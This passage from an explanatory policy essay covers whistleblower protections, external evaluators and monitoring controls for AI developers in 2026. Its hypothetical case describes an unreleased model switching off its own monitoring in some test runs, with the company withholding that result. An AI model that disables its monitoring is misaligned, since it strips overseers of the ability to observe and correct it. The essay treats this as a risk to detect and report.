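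Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, employees would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights (congress.wiki, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but warns that it could leave out contracted evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI law.

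Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and congress.wiki lists no progress since. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, this time covering contractors too, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress reliably passes that bill, so the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. In August it was still a proposal, and it will take effect only if the final act includes it. A House subcommittee separately proposed a programme for reporting the Defense Department's own AI incidents, with protected disclosures, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

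The draft SAFE AI Act would put inspectors inside the companies. Government evaluators would test models before a developer used them, even internally, and the commerce secretary could block a dangerous release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations. As of 4 December 2026, all three were still proposals. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

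Evaluators who worked inside an AI company could see evidence that an outside inspector might not know to request. But after years of working beside the company's staff, they might come to see things as the company does, so the government would need to rotate them.

### The White House accord

President Trump has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

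- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

In theory, this would prevent some of the military failures. The board committee would be responsible for warnings nobody else had dealt with, and the auditor would be outside the hierarchy. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, took the opposite view that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

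On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. Companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses these deadlines will not be breaking any law.

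Hiring an auditor may also achieve less than it seems. Companies pay their financial auditors too, and those auditors revealed only about a tenth of the externally detected frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. None of the four layers protects an employee who tells the auditor something that managers wanted to withhold. Koch points out that Sam Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea less than three weeks before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom was a point of contact for an evaluator.

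States could require outside evaluation. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The proposal has divided the industry, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

### A withheld test result

In a hypothetical case, an engineer in San Francisco maintains the computers on which a large developer tests its models. She notices that an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring in 9 of 300 runs. The company has given its outside evaluator the results of every test except this one, and is about to publish a safety report stating that the evaluator saw all the relevant results.

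Withholding the result may not itself be illegal, but publishing the false statement could well be, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The engineer therefore has a stronger legal position after the report is published than before, even though an earlier warning would do more good.

She is probably not a covered employee, since her job is to run computers, not assess risk. But California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a reasonably suspected breach of law to a government agency or a manager.

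| Whom she could tell | Her protection in December 2026 | Could they check? |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of law | Yes, but the manager may have withheld the result |
| The outside evaluator | Probably none | Only if the company provides the logs |
| California's attorney general | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, by demanding records |
| The EU's AI Office | Doubtful for a worker in California | Yes, if the company offers the model in the EU |
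| A member of Congress | Unclear | Not alone, but a committee could issue a subpoena |
| A reporter | Probably none | Only with documents or other sources |

The evaluator most needs the employee's information and would understand it fastest, but telling the evaluator is one of her riskiest choices. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not remove that risk, because it mainly protects reports to the government and within the company. It would, however, let her warn a federal agency before the company published anything, if she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific.

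For now, an engineer who reports a test to the attorney general would probably be safest giving its date and identification number and leaving the files where they are. Justin Watt had no documents, only details that detectives could check. An official who knows which log to demand can get it from the company, so the engineer doesn't need to remove anything secret. This fails if the company routinely deletes its logs before the demand arrives.

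An AI company and its evaluator could agree by contract that the evaluator automatically receives a list of every test run. The evaluator would then notice a missing result without any employee having to risk their job to report it. The contract could also promise that employees may answer the evaluator's questions.

### Trade secrets, security and mistaken reports

Developers object that whistleblowers could expose valuable methods to competitors. A 2016 US federal statute partly addresses this by letting people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law. The statute does not cover a danger that breaks no law, so Congress would have to extend it to match Grassley's standard.

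Security is a more serious objection, because a description of how a model got past its safeguards could help somebody do the same. Lawmakers also worry about spies and saboteurs among AI companies' staff. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would have the defense secretary issue voluntary guidance to certain AI contractors on reducing insider threats. Measures against insider threats could also catch whistleblowers, since an engineer who opens unfamiliar test files late at night is behaving much as a spy would.

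The armed forces let soldiers take classified evidence to a cleared inspector general but not to a newspaper. The same rule would suit AI developers if the government gave some office the clearance, expertise and authority to receive their employees' reports. Without such an office, a ban on disclosing secrets would leave each company to judge its own conduct.

Some reports will also be mistaken or malicious. David McBride was apparently wrong about his main complaint, and an engineer may see one alarming result without knowing that colleagues have traced it to a faulty test. A standard of reasonable belief protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who lie. A company may lose some time and legal fees over a mistaken report to an official, but the same mistake in a newspaper could harm it much more, so developers have their own reason to want a confidential route that employees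 trust.

The Pentagon has responded to weak complaints by requiring credible evidence before an investigation starts. That would be a bad rule for AI developers, because the evidence is usually in logs that employees cannot lawfully take and that outsiders will not see until an investigation begins.
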